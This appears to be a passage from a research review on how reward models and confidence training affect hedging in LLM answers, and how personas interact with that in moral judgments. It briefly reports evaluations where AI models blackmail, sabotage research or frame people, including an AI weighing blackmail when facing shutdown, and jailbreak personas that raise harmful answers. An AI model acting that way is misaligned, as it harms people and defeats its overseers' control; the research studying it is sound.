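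The human comparisons behind the reward model show a much weaker pattern. Hedges appeared in 5.02 percent of rejected texts and 4.47 percent of chosen ones, and boosters in 2.95 percent of rejected texts and 2.72 percent of chosen ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty but not in favor of certainty. However, the raters may have been reacting to errors. When the same researchers gave models exam questions, 32 percent of the hedged answers were right, compared with 53 percent of the boosted ones, so raters who cared only about accuracy would also have rejected more hedged answers.

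A newer experiment avoids this problem by changing only the wording. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, compared "The answer is" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of the same answer. They tested five reward models, four of them close to the state of the art, on questions about math, common sense and general knowledge. A sensible reward model that knows the subject should rank the answers in this order:

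flat and right ≥ hedged and right ≥ hedged and wrong ≥ flat and wrong

All five models tended to score unhedged wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. Their accuracy at picking the right answer also fell by 22.6 percent on average when that answer was hedged.

Fein and colleagues reduced this bias by finding and removing the direction in a reward model's internal activity that separates hedged from flat answers. Each reward model then scored flat answers higher on questions where it had ranked the answers correctly, and hedged answers higher where it hadn't. The correction also worked on a separate benchmark, so the hedging direction doesn't seem tied to one set of questions, which is some reason to expect it to affect moral answers too. But "I'm not entirely sure" casts doubt on the whole answer, whereas many moral caveats set a condition, such as "if the hospital treats honest mistakes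 fairly". The experiment doesn't show whether reward models penalize conditions.

### Whether the trained model becomes more confident

Zhou and colleagues found that the original GPT-3 and a version trained on example answers expressed uncertainty more often than certainty, while a version trained with human feedback did the opposite. This fits the idea that preference training makes models sound more certain, though the versions may have differed in other ways.

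In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) attached a high confidence score (7 to 10) or a low one (0 to 3) to copies of the same answer. Reward models consistently favored the copy with the high score, even when the original judges had rejected the answer. Preference-trained models also stated high confidence on a commonsense quiz more often than their earlier versions did.

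The effect of ordinary preference training on calibration is less clear than Leng and colleagues' summary suggests. They report that it increased calibration error, the average gap between how sure a model says it is and how often it is right. But in their results for Llama 3 8B, the error fell in 9 of 12 tests, largely because accuracy improved. On math problems with step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose from 55 to 74 percent while calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.26. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence must have risen only from about 98.5 to 99.6 percent.

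Lamparth and colleagues ran a more controlled test in 2026. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with one of the reward models that Fein and colleagues had found to be biased against hedging. In some runs, they also penalized longer answers. They then measured the model's accuracy and stated confidence on trivia questions, averaging over four runs for each setting.

| Training | Average length in tokens | Stated confidence | Trivia accuracy |
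|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 192 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| No length penalty | 204 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Medium penalty | 188 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Strong penalty | 170 | 0.84 | 0.41 |

Without a length penalty, the biased reward model did not make the assistant more confident. This is evidence that preference training does not always increase confidence, but it is limited because the training was short and the starting model had already been through its developer's post-training.

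With the strong length penalty, stated confidence rose by 4 percentage points and accuracy fell by 15, so the model became overconfident mostly because it was wrong more often. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty led the model to drop hedges, which the reward model already scored poorly, but they measured numerical confidence and did not count hedges. If their explanation is right, rewarding brevity could also make moral answers more categorical, because including conditions and competing reasons makes an answer longer.

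### Judges that favor hedging

Preference data can also favor hedged answers. Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, examined a dataset in which OpenAI's GPT-4V had rated answers to questions about images. Among pairs of answers whose lengths differed by at most 15 percent, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones (2,664 versus 1,794).

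When the researchers trained a small image-and-text model on such preferences, it used 2.3 times as many hedges on three benchmarks. On one of them, the share of answers with at least one hedge rose from 11 to 55 percent. The 2.3 figure comes from raw counts, so longer answers could explain part of the increase.

Hedging may be appropriate when describing images. When it is unclear whether a shape is a dog, writing "there appears to be a dog" risks a smaller error than writing "there is a dog". The rating model may therefore have rewarded accuracy as well as style. To isolate style, Liang and colleagues reworded 96 answers without changing their claims about the image, and three recent models gave the reworded answers slightly higher scores. But the rewording added hedges, an introductory phrase and a filler sentence, so hedging alone may not explain the difference.

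A second set of labels gives the clearest evidence that the choice of judge matters. Liang and colleagues used the same pool of answers but chose the preferred ones by a measure of how well the image supported them. These preferred answers contained only 1.02 times as many hedges as the rejected ones, so training on them would barely affect hedging, whereas training on the first judge's choices would teach the model to hedge.

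Reward models can learn to prefer either confident or hedged answers. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), researchers trained a reward model on pairs in which the chosen answer was usually longer and more hedged. Training raised the correlation between the model's preferences and the difference in hedging from 0.07 to 0.26. The chosen answers also contained more exclamation marks, so the experiment doesn't isolate hedging, but it shows that training can change how a reward model scores hedged answers.

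### Rewarding honest probabilities

Developers can also reward a model for knowing how likely it is to be right. In ordinary training on questions with checkable answers, a model gets 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a wild guess costs nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a probability q that its answer was right, and changed the reward to

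reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model states 0.9 and is right, it gets 1 − (0.9 − 1)² = 0.99. If it states 0.9 and is wrong, it gets 0 − (0.9 − 0)² = −0.81. The last column below gives the average reward for a model whose answers are right 60 percent of the time.

| Stated probability | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
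|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.35 |

The honest figure, 0.6, earns the most. This holds for any chance p of being right, because the average reward works out as

p² − (q − p)²

The second term disappears when q equals p, so the expected reward is always highest when the model honestly states its chance of being right. That reward is then p², which grows with p, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. Not every penalty for inaccurate probabilities encourages this. With a logarithmic penalty, a model that honestly stated a 30 percent chance of being right would get an average reward of about −0.31, but it could get 0 by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating a probability of 0.

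Damani and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5 7B, on questions that required combining facts from several passages. Calibration error was 0.37 after ordinary training and 0.03 with the new reward, while accuracy was almost the same (63.0 and 62.1 percent). On six other sets of questions, covering trivia, math, science and common sense, the error was 0.40 before this training, 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.21 with the new reward. The better calibration therefore carried over in part to new subjects, though all of them have right answers.

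A model can report accurate probabilities and still word its answers too confidently. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) imagines a model that reports 70 percent confidence on each of 50 questions and gets 35 right, but words every answer as "The answer is X." Its stated confidence matches its accuracy, but a reader who sees only the sentences will trust too many of them. DeVilling offers this as a philosophical argument, without data. It also applies to moral answers, since a model could accurately report 60 percent confidence next to "She must report it" and leave out everything that makes the case hard.

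### Rewarding "I don't know"

A simpler approach is to make silence worth more than an error. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave a model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. If the model has a chance p of being right, answering earns p − λ(1 − p) on average. This beats silence only when

p > λ / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50 percent likely to be right, and with λ = 10 that threshold rises to about 91 percent.

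On difficult math problems, raising the penalty λ from 0 to 10 reduced wrong answers from 11.4 to 2.75 percent. Abstentions rose from almost none to 34.39 percent, and right answers fell from about 89 to 63 percent. A very high penalty can make a model stop answering altogether, as happened in an experiment with logic puzzles when a model was trained with λ = 20.

Telling a model about the penalty had much less effect than training with it. Mohamadi and colleagues warned 11 leading models of the time that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer, but the models still typically abstained less than 1 percent of the time. This suggests that prompting for moral humility could have little effect on a model whose training rewarded it for always answering.

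Abstention is still a poor substitute for graded judgment. The reward scores each response as either a full answer or an abstention, so writing "probably", stating a condition or mentioning a competing duty does not increase it. A model trained this way on moral questions might answer less often but more categorically.

### The missing answer key

Both methods require a way to tell whether an answer is correct, and contested dilemmas have no agreed answer. Developers could use people's verdicts instead, but then the confidence they reward would depend on how they combine those verdicts, for example when 60 percent of people think the nurse should report her colleague.

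- If "correct" means agreeing with one randomly chosen person, the model earns the most by answering "report" and stating 0.6.
- If "correct" means agreeing with the majority, the model earns the most by answering "report" and stating 1.0.

Given the same dilemma and the same opinions, the second method trains the model to be certain about an issue that divides people 60 to 40. The first method produces a more moderate probability, but it is a forecast of what someone will say. That differs from how confident someone should be that a view is right, because a philosopher can be 95 percent sure of a view that most people reject, and a view that everyone shares can be wrong.

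One of Leng and colleagues' remedies for overconfidence needs no answer key. It compares an answer's score r with the average score of recent answers, and adjusts the reward according to the stated confidence s, on a scale from 0 to 1:

adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − average) × (s − 0.5)

If an answer scores 3 and the average is 1, stating a confidence of 0.9 raises the reward to 4.6, while stating 0.1 lowers it to 1.4. For an answer that scores below average, stating low confidence gives the higher reward. Developers could already apply this method to moral answers, but the model would learn to be confident in whatever answers the reward model scores highly.

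Ordinary preference training has a related problem. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that a reward model trained on pooled choices can't distinguish unanimous raters from evenly divided ones. That claim is too strong if many people rate the same pair of answers, because the loss then pushes the gap in scores to match the vote. A 60–40 split should produce a gap of about 0.4, and a 90–10 split a gap of about 2.2. But a small gap doesn't show whether people disagree strongly or all find the two answers about equally good, and a moral answer should probably sound different in those two situations.

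Style also has more influence when raters disagree about the verdict. Suppose half the raters want the nurse to report the error and half don't, but all of them slightly prefer unhedged wording. Over many comparisons, their votes on the verdict cancel out while their votes on wording add up. Undecided raters may add to this effect. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that when unsure people have to give a rating, it may not reflect a preference at all. If they choose the answer that reads better, their ratings teach the reward model about style instead of ethics.

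For these reasons, a model could learn a confident style from factual questions and carry it over to ethical ones. But in van Nuenen's study of relationship advice, the models hedged more than the human commenters, which would be surprising if a penalty on hedging carried over unchanged. Lamparth and colleagues also cite research showing that preferred answers in preference data tend to be more validating and indirect. Raters may want direct answers to factual questions but gentler ones about personal matters such as their marriage.

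No study seems to have directly tested whether training a model's confidence on factual questions changes its moral answers. Such a test would be fairly easy because Damani and colleagues have released their models. Someone could give the same dilemmas to the starting model, the one with ordinary training and the one trained for calibration, then record each answer's stated confidence and count its conditions and competing reasons. If the three models differed, factual training alone would have changed how they answer moral questions. A similar check on reward models would compare their scores for three versions of the same verdict: "She should report it", "I'm not entirely sure, but I think she should report it", and "She should report it if the hospital treats honest mistakes fairly".

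### What developers ask for

Developers also write down how their models should handle contested moral questions. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, tells the assistant to answer ethical questions with relevant context, such as laws, social norms and different cultural perspectives, generally without taking a stance. The exception is clear violations of fundamental human rights, such as slavery and genocide, which the assistant should plainly call wrong.

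Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models puts more weight on degrees of belief. Under it, Claude should hold calibrated uncertainty across ethical views instead of adopting one fixed framework, and should approach moral questions as humbly as open factual ones. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested issues and not volunteer opinions on the most divisive ones, but it should also avoid false balance. The constitution sets absolute limits on a short list of Claude's own actions, such as helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties, regardless of the arguments for them.

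One document has the assistant list several perspectives on a contested question without taking a stance, so it gives no judgment, graded or categorical. The other calls for calibrated uncertainty, which lets the assistant lean towards a verdict and explain how strongly and why. Neither approach provides correct answers to train against. If developers train for these aims by comparing answers, a judge still has to decide whether a moral answer expresses the right amount of doubt, and a judge biased against hedging could push the model away from the intended behaviour.

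## Whether confidence training changes the effect of a persona

Training that rewards confidence could make a model's moral answers firmer with or without a persona. It could also change how much a persona affects those answers. For example, telling the model to be a zealot might make its answers firmer by a larger amount than it did before the training. Only an experiment that varies both the training and the persona can separate these effects, and no published study seems to have done this with moral questions. The nearest evidence comes from other kinds of training and from measurements inside models, and it is mixed.

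### A two-by-two experiment

The experiment needs two copies of one model. One copy gets extra training that rewards confident answers, and the comparison copy gets the same amount of training without that reward. Each copy then rates the same dilemmas with a persona and without one. Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 5, so that rating extremity can't exceed 2.5, and the averages are as follows:

| Model | No persona | With persona | Persona effect |
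|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence-trained | 1.2 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Comparison | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

The interaction is the difference between the two persona effects:

interaction = 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4

The persona makes both models more extreme, but its effect is 0.4 larger in the confidence-trained one. Testing the models only with the persona would show a gap of 0.8 (2.1 against 1.3), but half of that gap exists without the persona.

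The scale's upper limit of 2.5 can hide an interaction. If the confidence-trained model had averaged 2.0 without a persona, a persona that would otherwise add 0.9 could add only 0.5. That would equal the persona's effect on the model without confidence training, so the measured interaction would be zero. If the confidence-trained model had started at 2.3, the persona could add only 0.2, and the interaction would be −0.3, wrongly suggesting that confidence training had weakened the persona's effect.

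After training on insecure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 mostly gave the top rating. Costa and Vicente point out that their measure of the differences between personas shrinks when nearly all answers share one rating. They left the model out of their main analysis because training on harmless code had disrupted it almost as badly as training on insecure code, and both versions answered most ordinary questions with code.

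Counting caveats has the same problem at the other end, since a model that never adds caveats has none to drop. Whether training appears to change the persona's effect can also depend on whether the experimenter subtracts or divides. Suppose a persona cuts the number of caveats per answer from 4 to 2 in the comparison model and from 2 to 1 in the confidence-trained one. It removes twice as many from the comparison model, but it halves the number in both. The experimenter should choose the calculation before seeing the data, and should pick dilemmas that get middling ratings without a persona.

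### Four ways the effects could combine

The comparison model isn't a blank slate, because an ordinary assistant has usually learned to qualify its moral answers. That leaves four possibilities:

- The effects add. The persona hardens both models equally.
- Training amplifies the persona. A model that has learned to sound sure plays a firm character more firmly.
- Trained caution resists the persona. The comparison model keeps its caveats while in character.
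- The persona displaces trained caveats. The comparison model drops them along with the Assistant's manner, and ends up about as blunt as the confidence-trained model.

In the nurse's case, displacement would mean that a model that normally adds "if the hospital treats honest mistakes fairly" drops that condition when speaking as a devout Catholic. The invented scores below illustrate each possibility, again assuming that the two models average 0.8 and 1.2 without a persona. The persona effect is in brackets.

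| Possibility | Comparison model with persona | Confidence-trained model with persona | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects add | 1.3 (0.5) | 1.7 (0.5) | 0 |
| Training amplifies | 1.3 (0.5) | 2.1 (0.9) | 0.4 |
| Caution resists | 0.9 (0.1) | 1.7 (0.5) | 0.4 |
| Persona displaces caveats | 1.7 (0.9) | 1.7 (0.5) | −0.4 |

Amplification and resistance produce the same interaction, so the two-by-two design can't tell them apart. A third model, trained to hold a conversation but not to be cautious or confident, could separate them. If a persona raised that model's extremity by 0.5, then a rise of 0.9 in the confidence-trained model would be amplification, and a rise of 0.1 in the comparison model would be resistance. Researchers at Anthropic made something close to this third model for some of the experiments in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). They trained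 a freshly pre-trained model on a small, broad set of chats meant only to teach it the chat format.

A negative interaction is also ambiguous, because either displacement or the end of the scale can cause one. Displacement should bring the two persona scores together at the character's own firmness (1.7 in the table), whereas the end of the scale should bring them together near 2.5.

### One character or all of them?

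Which possibility is most likely depends largely on what the training changes. Marks and colleagues describe post-training as refining one character, the Assistant. If confidence training changes only that character, a persona that replaces the Assistant should remove both the trained confidence and the trained caveats, and the two models should give similar answers in character. If the training changes how the model plays every character, its effect should carry over to the persona.

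Some results suggest that trained caution is tied mostly to the Assistant persona and is largely displaced when a model plays another character. Lu and colleagues put harmful requests to three open models, which gave harmful answers 0.5 to 4.5 percent of the time. When a system prompt first cast the model as a character such as an eco-extremist who promotes violence, the rate rose to between 65.3 and 88.5 percent. But the characters came from a collection of prompts designed to break safety training, so they are a poor guide to the effect of a prompt like "You are a Baptist." The study also measured responses to harmful requests, and refusing those is a different behavior from attaching conditions to a moral verdict.

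A much weaker prompt can have a similar effect. Kutasov and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 on a fictional scenario in which an AI can sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude. Changing the name alone seems to have weakened the effect of safety training, although the model still misbehaved quite often under the name Claude.

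Other results suggest that training can affect characters besides the Assistant. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on invented stories about AIs that behave well, to change what it expected of AI characters in general. Misbehavior fell significantly, although the stories weren't about the situations in the tests. Costa, Alves and Vicente found that a model's family accounts for nearly all of the variation in how stable its persona ratings are. This also fits the idea that training affects every character, but the families differ in much more than how their developers reward confidence.

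The OLMo-3 study by Zhou, Liu and colleagues is the most direct comparison of a model under the same personas before and after post-training. After post-training, the gaps between most pairs of opposed personas were wider, which resembles amplification, but the gap between genders was narrower, which resembles resistance. Because the study compared personas only with each other, it can't show whether either persona in a pair became more categorical.

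### Holding a model near the Assistant

Researchers can also change how far a model gets into character without retraining it. Lu and colleagues averaged a model's internal activity while it answered as the default Assistant, then subtracted its average activity while it fully played other roles. They call the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. In Qwen 3 32B, the traits at the Assistant's end included "flexible" and "grounded", and those at the other end included "dramatic".

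Steering means adding a multiple of the direction to the model's activity as it writes. Lu and colleagues did this with 50 roles that resemble the Assistant. When they told Qwen that it was an economist and asked where it came from, its answer was normally that Alibaba had developed it. With some steering away from the Assistant, its answer was that it was born in São Paulo. When they steered further, models often dropped the role for a mystical, theatrical style. A model can therefore adopt an identity to different degrees, and the same prompt could make its judgments more categorical by different amounts, depending on how firmly post-training ties the model to the Assistant.

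To tie a model more firmly, Lu and colleagues used what they call activation capping, which stops the activity from moving too far from the Assistant's end:

new activity = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's current activity, v is the Assistant direction (a vector of length 1), and h·v measures how Assistant-like the activity is. If h·v is 2 and the threshold τ is 5, the formula adds 3v to h, which raises h·v to 5. If h·v is 7, nothing changes. With the best settings, capping cut harmful answers to the jailbreak prompts by nearly 60 percent without hurting performance on tests of knowledge, math, instruction following and emotional intelligence.

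Capping is designed to make a model resist personas, so it allows a simpler version of the missing experiment. A researcher could give a capped and an uncapped model the same dilemmas, with and without a devout Catholic persona, and count the conditions and competing reasons in the answers. If the uncapped model lost its caveats under the persona, but the capped model kept them while still reasoning like a Catholic, the loss would come from moving away from the Assistant persona and not from the religious outlook. Lu and colleagues measured harm and role adoption, not hedging or moral verdicts, so the outcome is unknown.

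A persona's distance from the Assistant probably doesn't determine by itself how categorical a model becomes. In Qwen, "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the Assistant, but playing a demon led to more harmful answers afterwards. Similarly, a model might drop the Assistant's manner when playing either a poet or a zealot, but become categorical only as the zealot.

The no-persona baseline can also move. In long conversations with no system prompt, the models drifted away from the Assistant when users disclosed emotional distress or pressed them to reflect on their own nature. The content of the latest message predicted 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis. If the nurse's colleague told her story in tears, the model might already have drifted some way from the Assistant, and a persona would then seem to make less difference than with a dry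 summary of the same case.

It is also unclear how much of the Assistant's moderation comes from post-training. Lu and colleagues took the Assistant direction from post-trained models and used it to steer two models that had only been pre-trained. When asked to complete "My job is to", the steered models wrote more often as therapists and consultants, and less often about a religious or spiritual purpose. The Assistant therefore seems to build on careful human professionals in the pre-training text, and a persona based on such people could keep making graded judgments without being trained to be cautious.

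For Gemma 2 27B, the main differences between roles looked nearly identical before and after post-training. However, the base model was reading answers that the post-trained model had written. It can recognize the same characters, but it might play them differently when writing its own answers.

### Harmful training and extreme ratings

Costa and Vicente's experiment comes closest to a two-by-two design that crosses training with personas and measures moral ratings. Each version of their models (original, trained on harmless code and trained on insecure code) answered the questionnaire with and without personas. The insecure code taught bad behavior, not confidence, so the results can show that narrow training changes how a model plays a persona, but not that rewarding confidence would do the same.

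The insecure code raised GPT-4o's share of end-of-scale ratings under personas from 19 to 73 percent, but for answers without a persona, Costa and Vicente report only average scores for each moral foundation. If a is the percentage of end-of-scale ratings without a persona before the training, and b the percentage after it, then

interaction = (73 − b) − (19 − a) = 54 − (b − a)

The insecure code amplified the personas' effect only if it raised the no-persona share by less than 54 points, and it may well have raised it by more. In an earlier abstract, Costa and Vicente reported that models trained on insecure code gave answers close to the top of the scale when they had no persona. An average of 4.8 out of 5, for example, requires at least 80 percent of the ratings to be 5s. If the no-persona share rose from 30 percent (a) to 90 percent (b), the interaction would be −6, but the upper limit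 of the scale could easily account for that. Costa and Vicente have released their data, so someone could probably find the real values of a and b.

Training GPT-4o on harmless code raised its share of extreme ratings under personas by 29 percentage points, more than half the increase from training on insecure code. On a personality questionnaire with the same personas, training on harmless code barely changed the share (from 29.8 to 27.1 percent), while training on insecure code raised it to 60.4 percent. Researchers studying confidence training could therefore mistake the effect of any further training for an effect of the reward, unless they include an equally long neutral training run for comparison. Whether they make this mistake might depend on the questionnaire they use.

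Across four model families, training on insecure code widened the differences between personas' average ratings by an average of 70 percent. The answers also became less stable. GPT-4o answered ten times for each of 3,000 combinations of persona and question. Its highest and lowest ratings were at least four points apart in 109 combinations after training on insecure code, 2 after training on harmless code, and none before either. A persona that answers 5 on one try and 1 on the next gives extreme but inconsistent ratings, so a model's ratings can become more extreme while its judgments become less categorical in any ordinary sense.

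Costa and Vicente also looked for a cause inside Qwen3-235B. They recorded its activity for 1,000 persona prompts and calculated a participation ratio, which shows how many independent directions the differences between personas effectively use:

participation ratio = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Each λ is the amount of variation along one direction. If two directions each carry half the variation, the ratio is 2. If they carry 90 and 10 percent, it is about 1.2. In the model's last layer, the ratio fell 10.5 percent after training on insecure code, about 7 percentage points more than after training on harmless code. Averaged over all 94 layers, the extra drop was about half a percentage point, and there was one training run of each kind. Still, a model that distinguishes its characters along fewer directions might play them more crudely, which would affect every persona, not only the Assistant.

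### Two kinds of assertiveness

Training and a persona could also act on different parts of confidence. In *LLM Assertiveness can be Mechanistically Decomposed into Emotional and Logical Components*, Tsujimura and Tagade (2025) trained a very small model, Llama 3.2 1B, to predict human ratings of assertiveness for 645 texts. When they compared the model's internal activity across texts, the 25 most assertive texts fell into two groups, which they labeled emotional and logical. Removing the direction in that activity linked to the emotional group worsened the model's predictions for a wide range of texts, including unassertive ones, while removing the direction linked to the logical group mainly affected the logical texts.

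The effects of a zealot persona and a reward for confident factual answers might add together if the persona worked mainly through the emotional component and the reward mainly through the logical one. If both worked through the same component, whichever came second might have less left to change. This is speculation with little support from the study. The two groups among 25 texts could be an accident of the sample, and their labels are based on ChatGPT's summaries. Phrases of certainty, which reward models have been shown to react to, only slightly influenced the predictions. Above all, the model was rating other people's writing, and a direction that matters for recognizing assertive text may not control how assertively the model writes.

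### How far moral training carries over

A trained habit can persist when a model adopts a persona only if the habit carries over to situations unlike the training examples. Kutasov and colleagues tested this kind of carryover with ethical dilemmas that tempted an AI to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of runs. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts of an AI resisting very similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15 percent. When the training responses also included reasoning about ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

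A dataset of advice, in which the user faced the dilemma and the model gave a thoughtful, nuanced reply, worked even better for its size. About 3 million tokens (word pieces) of this advice matched the effect of about 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the model also did better on a broader test of misbehavior. The quality of the replies mattered a great deal. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution, the misbehavior rate was 19 percent.

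If moral caveats work the same way, a model that has learned why a verdict needs a condition should be more likely to keep that condition when it adopts a persona than a model that has only learned to copy hedged phrasing. Kutasov and colleagues didn't test this or measure hedging.

Learning to reason about ethics doesn't necessarily make a model's verdicts graded, either. In one example from a model trained on the advice, an AI about to be shut down considers five options, including blackmail, weighs the competing reasons at length, and firmly concludes that compliance "seems clearly right". Under van Nuenen and Sachdeva's word counts, that phrase would score as neutral because it contains one hedge ("seems") and one booster ("clearly").

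Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents describing Claude's character. Afterwards, a model answered questions about its beliefs differently when asked "what does Claude think" than when asked "what do you think", and the gap persisted even in the later Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers take this as a sign that the model doesn't fully identify with the character. In a persona experiment, asking a model what a devout Catholic would say is therefore a different treatment from telling it that it is one, because a model may know that a character is uncompromising without becoming uncompromising itself.

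### Running the experiment

Damani and colleagues released one version of Qwen2.5 7B trained with the ordinary reward and another trained to state honest probabilities. Researchers could give both the same dilemmas with a devout Catholic persona, a gardener persona and no persona, which would show whether training on facts changes the effect of a moral identity. The original model could be a third comparison, though it has had post-training of its own. A model this small may play any character crudely, so a null result wouldn't settle the question for larger models.

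The experiment should measure more than the text. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, warns that as models become more capable, more of their thinking may happen without appearing in what they write. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If this is also true of moral questions, a persona could remove the caveats from an answer while the model still represents the competing reasons internally. Repeating each dilemma would help detect this, since a verdict that keeps changing isn't settled, however flatly the model states it. Lindsey also says his team needs tools for reading internal activity partly to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment, which suggests developers can't yet predict such effects reliably from the training data.

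An interaction also takes more data than a simple persona effect. It combines the random error of four averages instead of two, so detecting an interaction as large as a given persona effect takes about twice as many dilemmas in each condition. With the invented scores from the start, where the comparison model's persona effect was 0.5 and the interaction 0.4, the number is

2 × (0.5 / 0.4)² ≈ 3.1

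times as many, assuming that ratings vary equally in all four conditions and that each condition uses different dilemmas.
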